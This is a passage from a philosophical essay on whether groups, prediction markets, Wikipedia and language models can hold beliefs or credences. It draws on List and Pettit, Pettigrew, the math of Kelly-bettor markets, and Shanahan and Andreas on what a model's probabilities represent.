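In the theory List developed with Philip Pettit, a group has beliefs of its own if it is an agent. An agent has beliefs about its surroundings, goals for changing them, and a capacity to pursue the goals in line with the beliefs. List defines beliefs by their function, as whatever states represent the world and, together with the goals, guide action. In a person these are states of the brain, and in a company they are arrangements of members, committees and procedures. The definition does not require consciousness, and List allows that even a thermostat might count as a trivial agent.

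The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is a good example of a group with identifiable states that play the part of evidence, belief and action. As Pettigrew describes it, committees gather evidence and form views about particular questions, other committees combine those views, and the organisation publishes the result.

An agent also has to be reasonably rational. If we can't make sense of a group's behaviour as pursuing goals based on beliefs, as in a stampede, we have no reason to call the group an agent. This requirement causes trouble for a group that forms its beliefs by majority vote. Suppose a board of three is considering a new factory. Let $p$ be the claim that demand will be high and $q$ the claim that the site is safe.

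| | $p$ | $q$ | $p$ and $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Member 2 | yes | no | no |
| Member 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each member is consistent, but the majority accepts both claims and rejects their combination. If the board will build only when demand is high and the site is safe, it has reason both to build and not to build. It can restore consistency by accepting $p$ and $q$ and inferring their combination, even though two of the three members reject it.

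List and Pettit prove that the problem extends beyond majority voting. Apart from special cases, no rule can guarantee a consistent and complete set of views on connected questions if the group's view on each question depends only on its members' views on that question. So to be reliably rational, a group must sometimes let its view on one question depend on its members' views on other questions. The group's beliefs can then differ from those of most members, which is why List and Pettit regard them as the group's own.

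Linear pooling does not allow this. With fixed weights, the pooled credence in a claim depends only on the members' credences in that claim. This alone does not disqualify a pool, because the pool is coherent without the extra dependence. If the three board members are certain of their answers, the equal average gives $p$ and $q$ 2/3 each and their conjunction 1/3. These credences are coherent. A person should have the same ones about a fair three-ticket lottery if $p$ is the claim that ticket 3 loses and $q$ the claim that ticket 2 loses, since both are true only when ticket 1 wins.

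The inconsistency returns if the board turns its credences into plain beliefs by accepting every claim with a credence above one half. It would then accept $p$ and accept $q$, but reject $p$ and $q$ together. The person with the lottery ticket has the same problem if she follows that rule, so the problem is no special reason to deny that groups have credences.

Learning from evidence gives a stronger reason for a group's opinion on one question to depend on its members' opinions on others. Acme's board averaged its members' credences with fixed weights, and it lost money because it didn't change those weights after news about the anvil factory. If the board updates the weights on the evidence, its credence about the balloon factory depends partly on what each member had expected of the anvil factory. A linear pool that updates properly therefore has the kind of dependence that List and Pettit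 require. So does an ideal base model within a single document, since what has been written about one subject affects how much weight each writer gets on the next.

Most pools lack the other features of an agent. An average of published opinions has no goals, and it guides no action until a person or organisation decides to use it. Acme's average is more plausibly a corporate belief than the epidemiologists' average is, even though both are calculated the same way, because Acme's board acts on its average.

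### Must group beliefs follow a rule?

List and Pettit conclude that a group agent's attitudes do not reduce to those of its members. Flanagan (2017), in *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?*, accepts their theorem but reads it as showing only that a group's attitudes cannot always both be fully rational and follow by a rule from the members' attitudes. He keeps the rule and accepts that groups are not wholly rational, whereas List and Pettit give up the rule so that groups can be rational.

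Flanagan's argument is about how people find out what a group intends. A person can tell others what she intends without their knowing anything about her neurons. A group can speak only through a spokesperson, who has to learn its attitude from the members' votes. This is possible only if a rule connects the votes to the attitude. Flanagan thinks other evidence is not enough, because behaviour may show anger but not a decision to ban a drug.

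Flanagan holds that a group's intentions need to meet only minimal conditions, such as not preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Courts seem to support him. A panel of judges decides a case by majority vote on the outcome, even when the majority's published opinions on the separate legal questions imply the opposite outcome. The judges don't vote again to remove the inconsistency, and people still say that the court has decided.

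This is plausible for formal decisions but less so for beliefs. Pettigrew describes a university whose pay and promotion practices make most sense if it believes that women's work is worth less than men's, although none of its members believes that. An observer could ascribe the belief to the university from these practices, without knowing any rule linking the belief to members' attitudes. Flanagan could answer that the university merely behaves as if it had the belief, but then he would have to explain why behaviour counts as evidence of belief in people but not in universities.

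If Flanagan is right, averaging is as suitable a rule as majority voting, and Acme's inconsistency does not show that its board has no credences. But a court's majority rule is an established practice of that court. An outsider can average the credences of any set of people, and doing so does not make averaging their rule.

### Beliefs by procedure

Pettigrew thinks that List ties corporate beliefs too closely to agency. He considers a jury whose members all believe that the defendant is guilty because they have seen conclusive proof. The judge then rules the proof inadmissible. Without it, the jurors would think the defendant innocent, so they set it aside as instructed and find him not guilty. Pettigrew holds that the jury believes the defendant is innocent, although no juror does.

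Pettigrew also denies that this jury is an agent. It does too little for anyone to find a pattern of beliefs and goals in its behaviour, and its verdict does not respond to all the evidence it received. He argues that the ascription is true because juries have rules for forming their views and this jury followed them. One might object that the rules produce a verdict and not a belief, since a jury that says "not guilty" may mean only that the prosecution failed to prove its case. Pettigrew can reply that people speak of what juries believe, and that someone who understands the rules knows what those people mean.

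On this account, a panel's rules are enough to give it a pooled credence. If they define its official probability as the average of its members' probabilities, that average is the panel's view, even if no member shares it and the panel has no goals.

### Can groups have degrees of belief?

Most of these accounts were written for plain belief, while a pooled credence is a number. List says that aggregate, common and corporate attitudes can all come in degrees. For aggregate attitudes this is easy, since an average is already a degree. Gilbert's account can include degrees in two ways. A panel may jointly accept that the chance of a rise in temperature is 50%, which is a plain belief about a chance. Or it may commit to acting as a single body that is half sure of a rise, which would affect how it bets and what precautions it takes. Lackey's account is harder to extend, because if a significant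 percentage of members had to share the same credence, the epidemiologists would have no group credence.

We can measure a group's credence by the bets it would take, without asking what any member thinks. As List notes, a person with a credence of 0.6 in a claim who cares only about expected profit will pay up to 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the claim is true. The same test works for a group that can buy tickets. Acme's board would pay up to about 20,560 dollars for a bet that repays 37,000 if exactly one factory succeeds, so its credence in that outcome is 5/9.

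The test needs many bets, because an observer learns little from a single purchase. When the board pays 20,000 dollars for the ticket, this shows only that its credence is above 0.54. The price a group will pay can also depend on things other than its credence. A charity whose statutes forbid gambling, for example, will refuse every ticket, however likely the event. The bets must also be consistent over time, and those of Acme's board were not.

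So whether bets can reveal a group's credence depends partly on what a credence is. Behaviourists regard credences as a way of describing orderly choices, so for them a group has credences if its choices are orderly enough. An insurance company would meet that standard if it set all its storm premiums from one probability and revised that probability sensibly after each season. Mentalists would also want to know whether the company has a real internal state that causes the premiums. List's functional definition places a group's beliefs in its procedures, so a mentalist could look for that state there.

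### Should people stop talking this way?

Pettigrew ends by advising people to stop ascribing beliefs to groups, at least where listeners are likely to misunderstand. He supposes that most senior officials in Bangladesh think Russia's invasion of Ukraine is just and that most citizens do not. "Bangladesh believes that the invasion is just" is then true if "Bangladesh" means the officials, but someone abroad who hears it may blame ordinary Bangladeshis for that view.

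The word "community" causes a different misunderstanding. If most LGBT+ people in a place think that marriage equality is a priority, "the LGBT+ community believes that marriage equality is a priority" is true as a summary. But it suggests that the community is an organisation with rules for forming its views, so listeners may take anyone who claims to speak for it as its spokesperson. Writers can avoid this by saying more exactly who believes what, even if the sentence gets longer.

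His advice applies well to saying "the internet thinks" something when a chatbot says it. Listeners may take the phrase to mean most people, most writers or a consensus. A more exact phrase is hard to find, because a pollster can list the people in a sample, but the writers behind a model's probability change with the context, and nobody knows how much weight each one gets. A careful speaker might say that, in contexts like this one, about 55% of the relevant writing continues with "yes".

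The advice is about wording, though. Pettigrew thinks many statements about group belief are true in the sense the speaker intends, so we can still ask in which senses they are true of a model's writers.

### The writers as a group

Most of the people whose texts train a language model do not know of one another. They wrote over many years and for different reasons, and they never agreed to hold any view together.

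A group that doesn't itself believe anything can still have aggregate attitudes. List distinguishes direct aggregation, as in an opinion poll, from behavioural aggregation, which infers attitudes from what people do, such as the prices at which they trade. A base model's probability is closest to behavioural aggregation, since it summarises what people wrote. It describes their attitudes only as far as their writing reveals them. Jokes, lies and copied text weaken the connection between the probability and those attitudes, and post-training weakens it further.

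Nearly every writer believes that Paris is in France. Such widespread beliefs fit Quinton's definition, and they may also fit Lackey's conditions as worded. But Lackey means her account for group agents, and the writers are not a group agent. Widespread beliefs may also be common attitudes, since nearly everyone expects everyone else to know where Paris is. A pooled credence of 0.55, however, is usually not one that most writers share, and no writer is aware that the others' opinions average 0.55.

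The training text includes the views of organised groups. An IPCC report states what its authors have agreed on, and they may well meet Gilbert's conditions among themselves. But they have no such agreement with the other writers in the training text, and the training penalty is calculated for their report in the same way as for any other sequence of tokens.

Training a language model differs from a jury's procedure for forming a collective view. Jurors know that they are on a jury and follow its rules as jurors, whereas the writers of the training text follow no common rules, and many of them wrote before language models existed. Someone could argue that training still forms a collective view because it takes in people's writing and returns a number. But an opinion poll also has a strict procedure, and this does not turn the people it samples into a committee.

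To predict the writers' text well, an observer has to treat them as different people rather than as one believer. A and B answer "yes" twice in the same text more often than a single writer who answered "yes" at their average rate would.

The writers could acquire a pooled credence as a group if they organised themselves and adopted a model's figure as their official view. It would then be theirs because they had adopted it, wherever the figure came from. As things are, the accounts give these results:

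| Account | What a group needs in order to believe something | Do the writers meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate attitude | Some rule summarises the members' attitudes | Yes, as far as their writing reveals their attitudes |
| Quinton's summary view | All or most members have the belief | For widespread beliefs, but rarely for a pooled credence |
| Common attitude | All members have it, believe that the others do, and so on | Perhaps for a few obvious facts, but not for a pooled credence |
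| Gilbert's joint commitment | Members openly agree to accept the view together | No |
| Lackey's Group Agent Account | Many members believe it, on grounds that fit together | On its wording, for some widespread beliefs, but the writers are not a group agent |
| List and Pettit's group agency | An organisation with beliefs, goals and the capacity to act on them | No |
| Belief by procedure | The group's own rules settle what it believes | No |

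## Do prediction markets and encyclopedias believe anything?

People ascribe beliefs to prediction markets and encyclopedias, as they do to juries. Reporters write that the markets expect a president to win, and a student may say that Wikipedia knows which country lies south of Rwanda. If traders bet in a certain way, the price in a prediction market is the same weighted average as an ideal base model's probability. A market can produce this average even if nobody believes it. An encyclopedia, like a model, draws on the writing of many people. Its text has no beliefs either, but its editors follow common rules, so they have a better claim than traders do to hold views as a group.

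### Bets that balance at an average

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay one dollar if an event happens and nothing otherwise. List gives the example of the Iowa Presidential Election Market, where the price of a bet on Barack Obama fell in 2012 after a debate in which viewers thought he had done worse than Mitt Romney. People often read a price of 55 cents as a 55% chance. Whether the price is also an average of the traders' credences depends on how much each of them bets.

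Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, suppose that every trader follows the Kelly criterion, a rule for choosing stakes. Staking everything on a favourable bet gives the highest expected profit, but a single loss leaves the gambler with nothing, and over many bets ruin becomes almost certain. Small fixed stakes avoid ruin but don't let winnings build on one another. The Kelly criterion picks the stake that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run, which is also the stake that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. If a contract costs $\pi$ and a trader's credence in the event is $p$, she stakes this fraction of her money:

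$$\frac{p-\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

If her credence is below the price, she bets against the event and stakes $(\pi-p)/\pi$.

Suppose Mara and Tom have 100 dollars each, and Mara's credence in some event is 0.9 while Tom's is 0.2. At a price of 0.55, Mara stakes 0.35/0.45 of her money, about 78 dollars, and buys 141 contracts that each pay a dollar if the event happens. Tom stakes 0.35/0.55 of his, about 64 dollars, on the event not happening. His contracts cost 45 cents each, so he also buys 141, and the market balances. At a price of 0.60, the market would not balance, because Mara would want 125 contracts and Tom 167.

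The balancing price is the average of 0.9 and 0.2, and this is no accident. A Kelly bettor with wealth $w$ wants $w(p-\pi)/(\pi(1-\pi))$ contracts, where a negative number means a bet against the event. Every contract has two sides, so these numbers must sum to zero over all traders. The denominator is the same for everyone and drops out, which leaves

$$\pi=\sum_i w_i\,p_i,$$

where $w_i$ is trader $i$'s share of all the money. The price is a linear opinion pool, with wealth as the weight.

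### Money moves by Bayes' rule

If the event happens, Mara ends up with about 164 dollars and Tom with 36. Her wealth has been multiplied by 0.9/0.55 and his by 0.2/0.55. In general, each trader's share of the money is multiplied by the probability they gave to the actual outcome, divided by the price of that outcome. Bayes' rule has the same form, if we treat a trader's share as the prior probability that this trader is right. If the two then bet on another event of the same sort and neither has changed their mind, the new price is $0.82\times0.9+0.18\times0.2$, or about 0.77. If the first event had not happened, Mara would have about 22 dollars, Tom would have about 178, and the next price would be about 0.28.

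Suppose writers A and B answer "yes" in 90% and 20% of their texts and start with equal shares of the text. After one "yes", A's share rises to 0.82 and the probability of another "yes" is 0.77. A prediction market gives the same numbers because it uses the same formula, with shares of money in place of shares of text.

Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated a market of 100 Kelly bettors with equal wealth and random credences, who bet 150 times on an event that happened half the time. The price closely followed the frequency of the event so far. After 15 rounds, in 10 of which the event had happened, the richest traders were those with credences near 2/3. The spread of wealth over credences matched the probabilities of a single observer who had started with no idea of the frequency and updated by Bayes' rule. They write of the market's "composite agent", which updates correctly although no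 trader in the simulation ever changed a credence.

The composite agent depends on how the traders bet. Many real gamblers stake only a fraction of the Kelly amount, which Beygelzimer and colleagues prove is equivalent to betting the full amount with a credence between the gambler's own and the market price. When they simulated 100 traders who each staked a fifth of the Kelly amount, the price fluctuated more than under full Kelly betting. It tracked a frequency that weighted recent events more than old ones, although a good observer of a steady process would weight them all equally.

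A market of full Kelly bettors also has a proven guarantee that holds whatever happens. Suppose that after each event we score the market with $-\log p$, the penalty used to train language models, where $p$ is the price the market had given to the actual outcome. Over any series of events, the market's total penalty exceeds that of its best trader by at most $\ln(1/w)$, where $w$ is that trader's share of the money at the start. For Mara and Tom the excess is at most 0.69, however many events they bet on. The same bound applies to an ideal average over writers. If a writer produced 1% of the training text, the average predicts that writer's next document with a total penalty at most 4.6 higher than that of a predictor that knew who the author was from the start.

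A prediction market shifts money to the traders whose credences fitted what happened, while a language model shifts weight to the writers most likely to have produced the text so far. After a text that opens with "The Earth is flat", the model gives more weight to people who believe in a flat Earth. Those people would lose money in a market on the Earth's shape. Traders' wealth also carries over from one bet to the next, whereas the model's weights on writers reset with every new context.

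### When the price is not the average

Economists read prediction market prices as probabilities before anyone had justified doing so. Manski (2005) objected in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* that a price need not equal the traders' mean belief. He supposed that traders are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about expected profit. Such a trader puts her whole budget on whichever side she thinks is underpriced, even if only slightly. The price then equals the share of the money on the event's side. If rich and poor traders have similar opinions, the price is also the share of traders whose credence is above it.

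If Mara and Tom were risk-neutral, each would bet all 100 dollars and the price would be 0.50 instead of 0.55. It would still be 0.50 if their credences were 0.51 and 0.01, which average 0.26, or 0.99 and 0.49, which average 0.74. Manski proves that at a price of $\pi$ the mean credence can lie anywhere between

$$\pi^2\quad\text{and}\quad 2\pi-\pi^2.$$

At a price of 0.55, the traders' mean credence can be anywhere between about 0.30 and 0.80. It is near 0.30 when 55% of the traders have credences just above 0.55 and the rest are certain that the event won't happen, since $0.55\times0.55$ is about 0.30. It is near 0.80 when 55% are certain that the event will happen and the rest have credences just below 0.55. The range is narrower when the price is near 0 or 1. At a price of 0.95, for example, the mean is above 0.90. Manski also shows that the price stays the same if traders move their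 credences towards it without crossing it.

Gjerstad (2004), in *Risk Aversion, Beliefs, and Prediction Market Equilibrium*, replied with a model of risk-averse traders. Economists measure risk aversion with a coefficient that is 0 for Manski's traders and 1 for Kelly bettors. At 1, the price equals the mean credence whatever the spread of opinion. If opinions lie symmetrically around their mean, a coefficient a little below 1 pulls the price towards one half, and a coefficient above 1 pushes it away. Gjerstad cites estimates of 0.5 to 1.5 for real people. In his calculations, coefficients in that range keep the price close to the mean if opinions cluster around a single peak.

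Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, call Manski's case the worst case. When they spread traders' credences evenly over a range of ten percentage points, the price was typically within one point of the mean credence, except when traders were risk-neutral. The gap grew when opinions differed more and when the price was near 0 or 1.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz also looked at real prices from the 2004 American presidential election. On the eve of the election, a contract on George W. Bush's re-election cost 55 cents, and polls found that about 62% of people thought he was more likely to win than John Kerry. They assumed that the public and the traders had similar opinions, and calculated which distributions of credence would fit both figures. The mean credence was between 0.54 and 0.59 under every attitude to risk they tried.

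A base model that learned from one-word predictions by the people in those polls would have given Bush about 0.62, because its probability would have reflected how many people gave each answer. The price in a market of Kelly bettors reflects how sure people are, since those who are barely convinced stake very little. Risk-neutral traders stake everything even when barely convinced, so Manski's price behaves like a head count and has wide bounds like those he derived for yes-or-no surveys.

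In a second test, Wolfers and Zitzewitz used 1.4 million forecasts from a football contest whose scoring rewards honest probabilities. They dropped the 40% or so of players who often gave 0 or 1, which they report made little difference. Prices in a real-money market were close to the players' average forecast but somewhat further from one half, as expected if traders were more cautious than Kelly bettors. The best-fitting coefficient of risk aversion was 5, compared with 1 or 2 in a survey about share prices. Price therefore equals mean credence exactly only in a model market, and in real markets it is a fair approximation whose quality varies.

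The final version of Manski's paper mentions these replies and concludes that a price generally depends on the traders' beliefs, budgets and attitudes to risk together. Attitudes to risk even affect the type of pool. Beygelzimer and colleagues report that if each trader's aversion to a given gamble stays the same however rich they are, the price is a weighted geometric average, which would be 0.60 for Mara and Tom. So Mara and Tom, with fixed credences of 0.9 and 0.2, can produce prices of 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60, depending only on their attitudes to risk. A person's credence in rain should not depend on whether she likes gambling, which is a reason not to treat the price as the market's credence.

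A market price can be useful even if it isn't the traders' mean belief. Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004), a blog post on Manski's first draft, questions whether anyone ever claimed that it was. Supporters of prediction markets say that the price is a good predictor, perhaps the best, and Manski offered no better way to combine what traders know. That is a fair defence of relying on prices, and it makes the question of whose belief a price represents less urgent for a forecaster. But it doesn't justify phrases such as "the market believes", since a thermometer can also be accurate without believing anything.

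### Coherent prices without a believer

Prices in a prediction market are usually coherent, and List calls this coherence a by-product of market incentives. If a contract on an event costs 55 cents and a contract on the opposite costs 40, anyone can buy both for 95 cents and collect a dollar whatever happens. If the two prices sum to more than a dollar, a trader can profit by selling both. People who notice such gaps trade on them, which moves the sum towards one dollar. List sees no need to posit a group agent to explain this coherence, which he contrasts with the coherence we expect of a rational agent.

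An ideal base model's probabilities for a claim and its denial need not sum to 1, because different people may write in the two contexts. Unlike in a prediction market, no one can profit by correcting the mismatch, and the training penalty doesn't include a comparison of the two probabilities.

An outsider can both buy and sell at 55 cents, but each trade is with an individual trader, so the price may not pass the betting test for a group's credence. Tom sells Mara her contracts because he thinks they are worth 20 cents. As the formula shows, a Kelly bettor whose credence equals the price stakes nothing, so nobody in the market is betting on a credence of 0.55. A trader may come to hold that credence by deferring to the price. Beygelzimer and colleagues note that economic theory recommends this among fully rational traders, though nobody would trade if they all did it.

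Friedrich Hayek wrote in 1945 that a single price can bring about the solution that "one single mind possessing all the information" might have reached (quoted in Manski). Kelly bettors with fixed credences do not always achieve this, because their price is a linear pool, which averages their credences without adding up their separate pieces of evidence. Averaging works better when the traders' opinions are noisy estimates of the same quantity, and Wolfers and Zitzewitz point out that the mean is an efficient estimate if the errors are normally distributed. The theorem about Kelly bettors assumes that traders don't learn from the price. Real traders may do so, which could bring the price closer to Hayek's ideal.

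### Does Wikipedia testify?

Hayek's single mind is only a comparison, but many readers believe an encyclopedia much as they would believe a person. When a friend tells you that a bridge has closed, you can ask how she knows, and you can blame her if she made it up. Philosophers call this kind of source testimony. It's less clear who is testifying when you read in a Wikipedia article that the bridge closed in 1974. One person may have typed the sentence, another may have corrected the date, and hundreds may have read it and left it alone.

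In *Wikipedia and the Epistemology of Testimony* (2009), Deborah Tollefsen considers whether Wikipedia itself might be the source of its testimony, and if so, what basis readers have for judging how far to trust it. She treats group testimony, in which a group as such informs others, as a paradigm of collective epistemic agency.

Wikipedia's editors work under written rules. They may add only what published sources support, must describe disputes in proportion to each side's support in those sources, and may not publish their own research. They argue about changes on each article's discussion page. If a group's rules can settle what it believes, as in Pettigrew's example of the jury, then a sentence that has survived this process is Wikipedia's view, whether or not any editor privately agrees with it.

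This account also explains why a vandal's false sentence is not Wikipedia's view during the ten minutes it stays in an article. Under the group's rules, a sentence can appear in the text without the group accepting it. The writers of a training text have no such rules, so a joke or a lie adds to the frequencies the model learns, just as a sincere statement does.

In much of the encyclopedia, editors who follow these rules seem to make claims only about what the sources say. But an ordinary article states that a bridge closed in 1974 without adding "according to published sources", and readers take it as a statement about the bridge.

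Readers need a reason to trust testimony, and Wikipedia's anonymous editors don't offer the usual ones. Goodwin, in *The Authority of Wikipedia*, observes that if we may rely on people only because of what they know, we should never believe Wikipedia, because we can't assess what its contributors know. She proposes that their passion for the project, which the site's design makes visible, gives readers a different reason. The philosopher Don Fallis judges Wikipedia by its results. According to The Signpost (2009), a newspaper written by Wikipedia's editors, he argues that Wikipedia on the whole has good "epistemic consequences" and that its virtues outweigh its flaws. His argument could extend to a language model, whose answers people can check for accuracy, but Goodwin's could not extend to the writers of the model's training text, who had no common project to be passionate about.

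Editors can also combine many people's writing in ways that averaging does not allow. An editor who finds that dozens of websites copied one reporter's claim can count them as a single source. If Pettigrew's two historians had each published the document they found, an article could set the two halves of the proof side by side. Wikipedia's rule against original research would stop the editors from drawing a conclusion that no source had drawn, but a reader could draw it.

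An encyclopedia without editors would look like the one Andreas imagined, in which articles by authors with different beliefs contradict one another. *LLMPEDIA* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) comes close to building one. The researchers had language models write roughly 1.3 million articles using only what the models had retained in training, then checked a sample claim by claim. Readers of the site can compare articles on the same subject by different models, or by models that wrote under different personas. Wikipedia's editors eventually settle on one version of each article, but *LLMPEDIA* keeps the different versions side by side and has no process for choosing between them.

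### What "Wikipedia knew" means

Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher at Imperial College London, uses an encyclopedia to explain what is wrong with saying that a language model knows things. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), he imagines that Alice asks her friend Bob, and then a program built on a language model, which country lies south of Rwanda. Both answer Burundi, and Alice remarks that both knew the answer.

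Shanahan argues that "know" means one thing when we say that a person knows where Burundi is and another when we say that a language model does. A person can find out whether a sentence is true by looking, asking someone or arguing it through. A language model on its own predicts which words are likely to come next, and knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" is not the same as knowing where Burundi is. Similarly, someone who expects "little" after "Twinkle, twinkle" doesn't know any fact about the world as a result. Shanahan accepts that a model "encodes" or "contains" knowledge, as an encyclopedia does, but he would take the statement that Wikipedia knows where Burundi is as a figure of speech.

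He is right about the text. But "Wikipedia" can also mean the people who maintain it, and they can do most of what Bob can. If the border moved, some of them would read about it and change the article, and others would check the change. On List and Pettit's definition, which requires states that represent the world and guide action towards goals, the community has some claim to know where Burundi is. A model's developers can also correct it, but they are not the people whose writing it averages, so their corrections do not make the average the writers' view.

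Shanahan agrees that a model summarises a population. He argues that it models what an enormous number of people produce collectively and can draw on expertise in many fields, so he warns against thinking of its answers as those of an average person in the street. When it solves a reasoning problem, he writes, the correct answer need only be a likely collective response, not a likely response from any individual. His view is close to reading a model's probabilities as a linear pool, and he also denies that the bare model believes anything.

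Shanahan's "Talking About Large Language Models" led some readers to think that he regarded beliefs in machines as impossible. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (Shanahan, 2024), he replies that his claim was about when the word "belief" is appropriate. He suggests that the word's original use is in situations where, for example, one person asks another whether a pot is full of water, and the other goes to look and reports back. A system that only returns probabilities for the next token has little in common with that situation. A chatbot has slightly more, and a system that can see, fetch web pages or move a robot's arm has more still.

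By this standard, a market is closer to having beliefs than the text of an encyclopedia is. Its prices change when an event happens because people trade on it, while a printed encyclopedia stays the same. But a market responds only to events that somebody has written a contract about, and it relies on the people who settle the contract to check what happened.

Shanahan's remarks on feedback also complicate the contrast between Wikipedia and a model. He imagines a politician, Boris Frump, whom half the public reveres and half reviles. A base model might be equally likely to continue "Boris Frump is a" with a compliment or an insult. If developers train it on the judgements of raters whom they have told to prefer neutral replies, it will produce something like "a well-known politician", which reads rather like the first line of an encyclopedia article. The instruction to raters resembles an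 editorial policy. But raters typically compare and score whole replies, whereas an editor can remove one false date and cite the source that refutes it. The developer also sets the policy without the agreement of the admirers and critics whose writing the model learned from, and the neutral reply hides the even split between them.

### A technology for using what other people know

If prices and encyclopedias are useful without being beliefs, perhaps language models belong with them. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues argued that people should stop seeing large models primarily as intelligent agents. They compare the models to writing, print and internet search, which let people use information that others have accumulated, and to markets and state bureaucracies, which reorganise such information and help large numbers of people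 coordinate.

Farrell and colleagues compare language models to technologies such as print, markets and bureaucracies. The comparison fits an average over writers well, since both depend on what other people have written, but it does not settle whether anyone believes the result. Print and markets don't require anyone to believe what they produce, but a bureaucracy may belong to a state, which List counts among the groups that can have beliefs of their own. The comparison therefore covers both technologies that have no beliefs and technologies that help form a group agent's beliefs. A language model could be like either, depending on the organisation that uses it.

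The closer comparison between the three systems turns on what happens to individual contributions.

| | Prediction market | Wikipedia | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What gives a contributor more influence | Money, which accurate bets increase | Sources and arguments that other editors accept | More text in the training data, and a better fit with the context |
| What a false contribution costs | The trader's stake | Other editors can delete it | Nothing |
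| Record of who contributed what | A list of trades | The history of each page | None in the model |
| What a new question requires | A contract and willing traders | An article and willing editors | Only a prompt |

Writers of training text sometimes had a great deal at stake. A doctor who publishes a wrong dose, for example, may lose her licence. But training doesn't account for these risks, except where they affected what people wrote or how much of it they published. In a prediction market, traders must put up money to have any influence, and those who lose money have less influence afterwards.

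Records matter because they let readers trace a claim or a number to its sources. A reader who doubts a Wikipedia sentence can find out when it appeared, which account added it and what it replaced, but can't find out which writers a model's probability of 0.55 came from or ask them to reconsider.

A model can immediately give a probability for any question, while most questions are too minor for anyone to open a market or write an article about them. This is a great advantage, but it weakens the case that the model summarises opinions. If a market opened a contract on whether the textile plant that Potash invented for his tests will close, traders would have to think about the plant and form credences before anyone could average them. A model gives a probability even though no writer has heard of the plant. We can still call that probability an average, but it is an average of what writers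 would be likely to say if the question came up in their texts, not of opinions they have already formed.

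## Can a pooled credence be the language model's own?

An average of other people's opinions can become somebody's own credence. In principle it could also become a language model's, depending on how the model uses the number. Philosophers also disagree about whether the believer would be the model, a single conversation or a character the model plays. In one large test, the strongest models answered and decided as if they had a single degree of belief about each case, but the test couldn't show whether that degree of belief was an average over writers.

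### Do only the imagined authors believe anything?

Andreas denies that his encyclopedia network has beliefs, and says the same of any language model that learned from people with incompatible beliefs. Other researchers have tried to make such models' beliefs more consistent, but Andreas sees no reason to expect a model as a whole to encode a belief about any proposition, because beliefs exist "only for individual agents being modeled in context".

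Andreas's example is a text that begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are". Suppose the program draws "sentient" as the next word. To continue plausibly, the model has to predict what else someone who thinks root vegetables have feelings would say. Few people think so, and the model had no commitment to the idea before the program drew the word. On Andreas's view, the probability of "sentient" before the draw reflects how often writers say such things, and the belief that shapes the rest of the text is that of an imagined author.

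The best evidence for his view is that the beliefs change from one text to the next. Two articles from the encyclopedia network may contradict each other, which we would not expect if the writer believed the first one. But contradictions count against plain beliefs more than against credences. Someone with a credence of 0.5 who had to write "yes" or "no" in every article might toss a coin each time, and two of her articles would then disagree half the time. The network also started every article with the same probabilities, so its contradictions don't rule out a credence of 0.5. They don't establish one either, because the network used its probabilities only to choose words.

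Another of Andreas's examples is harder to divide among different authors. He asked a version of GPT-3 to continue a story about Pat, who watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When the prompt described Pat as a physicist, Pat predicted in the continuation that they would fall at the same rate. When the prompt said that Pat had never seen the demonstration, Pat predicted that the ball would land first, and the continuation included a statement that this was incorrect. The correction is not Pat's belief. Andreas could attribute it to an imagined narrator, but if a model corrected its characters in the same way in every story, it would be simpler to attribute the belief about physics to the model.

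His argument also applies only where the authors disagree. It gives no reason to deny that a model believes Paris is in France, since the authors' beliefs on that point are compatible.

On a related view, which Lederman and Mahowald (2024) call "bibliotechnism" in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, a model's words are not its own. Language models are technologies like photocopiers, which pass on information without creating any. A photocopy of a letter means what the letter means, and Lederman and Mahowald argue that even a new sentence from a model may inherit its meaning from human writing. On such a view, a probability of 0.55 would be a fact about the writing the model was trained on. But they also raise what they call the novel reference problem. A model sometimes seems to refer to something that no person has written about, so its words could not have inherited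 their reference from earlier text.

### Does it matter that the number came from others?

Suppose a health minister asks the three epidemiologists about polio, hears 20%, 60% and 70%, and settles on 50%. She plans the vaccine budget on that figure, reports it to parliament, and lowers it after an outbreak. The figure is her credence because she uses it in these ways, even though she got it by averaging. Most people's beliefs about polio also come from others. If a model used an average as the minister does, it would be hard to deny that the credence was the model's.

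List and Pettit's definition of an agent supports this argument, because it requires only beliefs, goals and a capacity to act on them, wherever the beliefs came from. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List 2021) applies the same definition to machines.

List thinks AI systems and organisations can both meet these conditions. He suggests that group agents are a special kind of AI system, with people instead of electronics as the hardware. Both combine information from many sources and have to be rational as a whole to function well. His examples of AI systems include driverless cars, drones and financial trading programs.

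Someone might object that an AI system's actions are only those of the people who made it. List replies that parents help to make their children who they are, yet an adult child is a separate agent. He adds that a company's attitudes can't change unless some of its members' attitudes do, whereas people usually only cause an AI system to have the states it has.

List writes about designers and operators, but the distinction also applies to the writers of a training text. If all of them changed their minds, a trained model's probabilities would stay the same, whereas the average credence of the three epidemiologists changes as soon as one of them revises their own. In this respect a trained model is more separate from its writers than a company is from its members. That leaves room for the model to have a credence of its own, but it doesn't prove that it has one. An old opinion poll has no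 beliefs, and its results also stay the same when the people it sampled change their minds.

The comparison with the minister also makes a base model seem a better candidate for having its own credence than it is. She treats the epidemiologists' figures as evidence about polio, while a base model is trained to predict what they write. If each epidemiologist writes the answer they find more likely, two write "yes" and one writes "no", so the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.67, while the minister's figure is 50%. A base model also does not use its figure to plan a budget or pursue any other obvious goal. List says that some weaker AI systems might be best viewed as advanced tools. An assistant that makes decisions for its users comes closer to his definition, although post-training makes its probabilities a less accurate average of the original writers' opinions.

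### Does it belong to a conversation or to a character?

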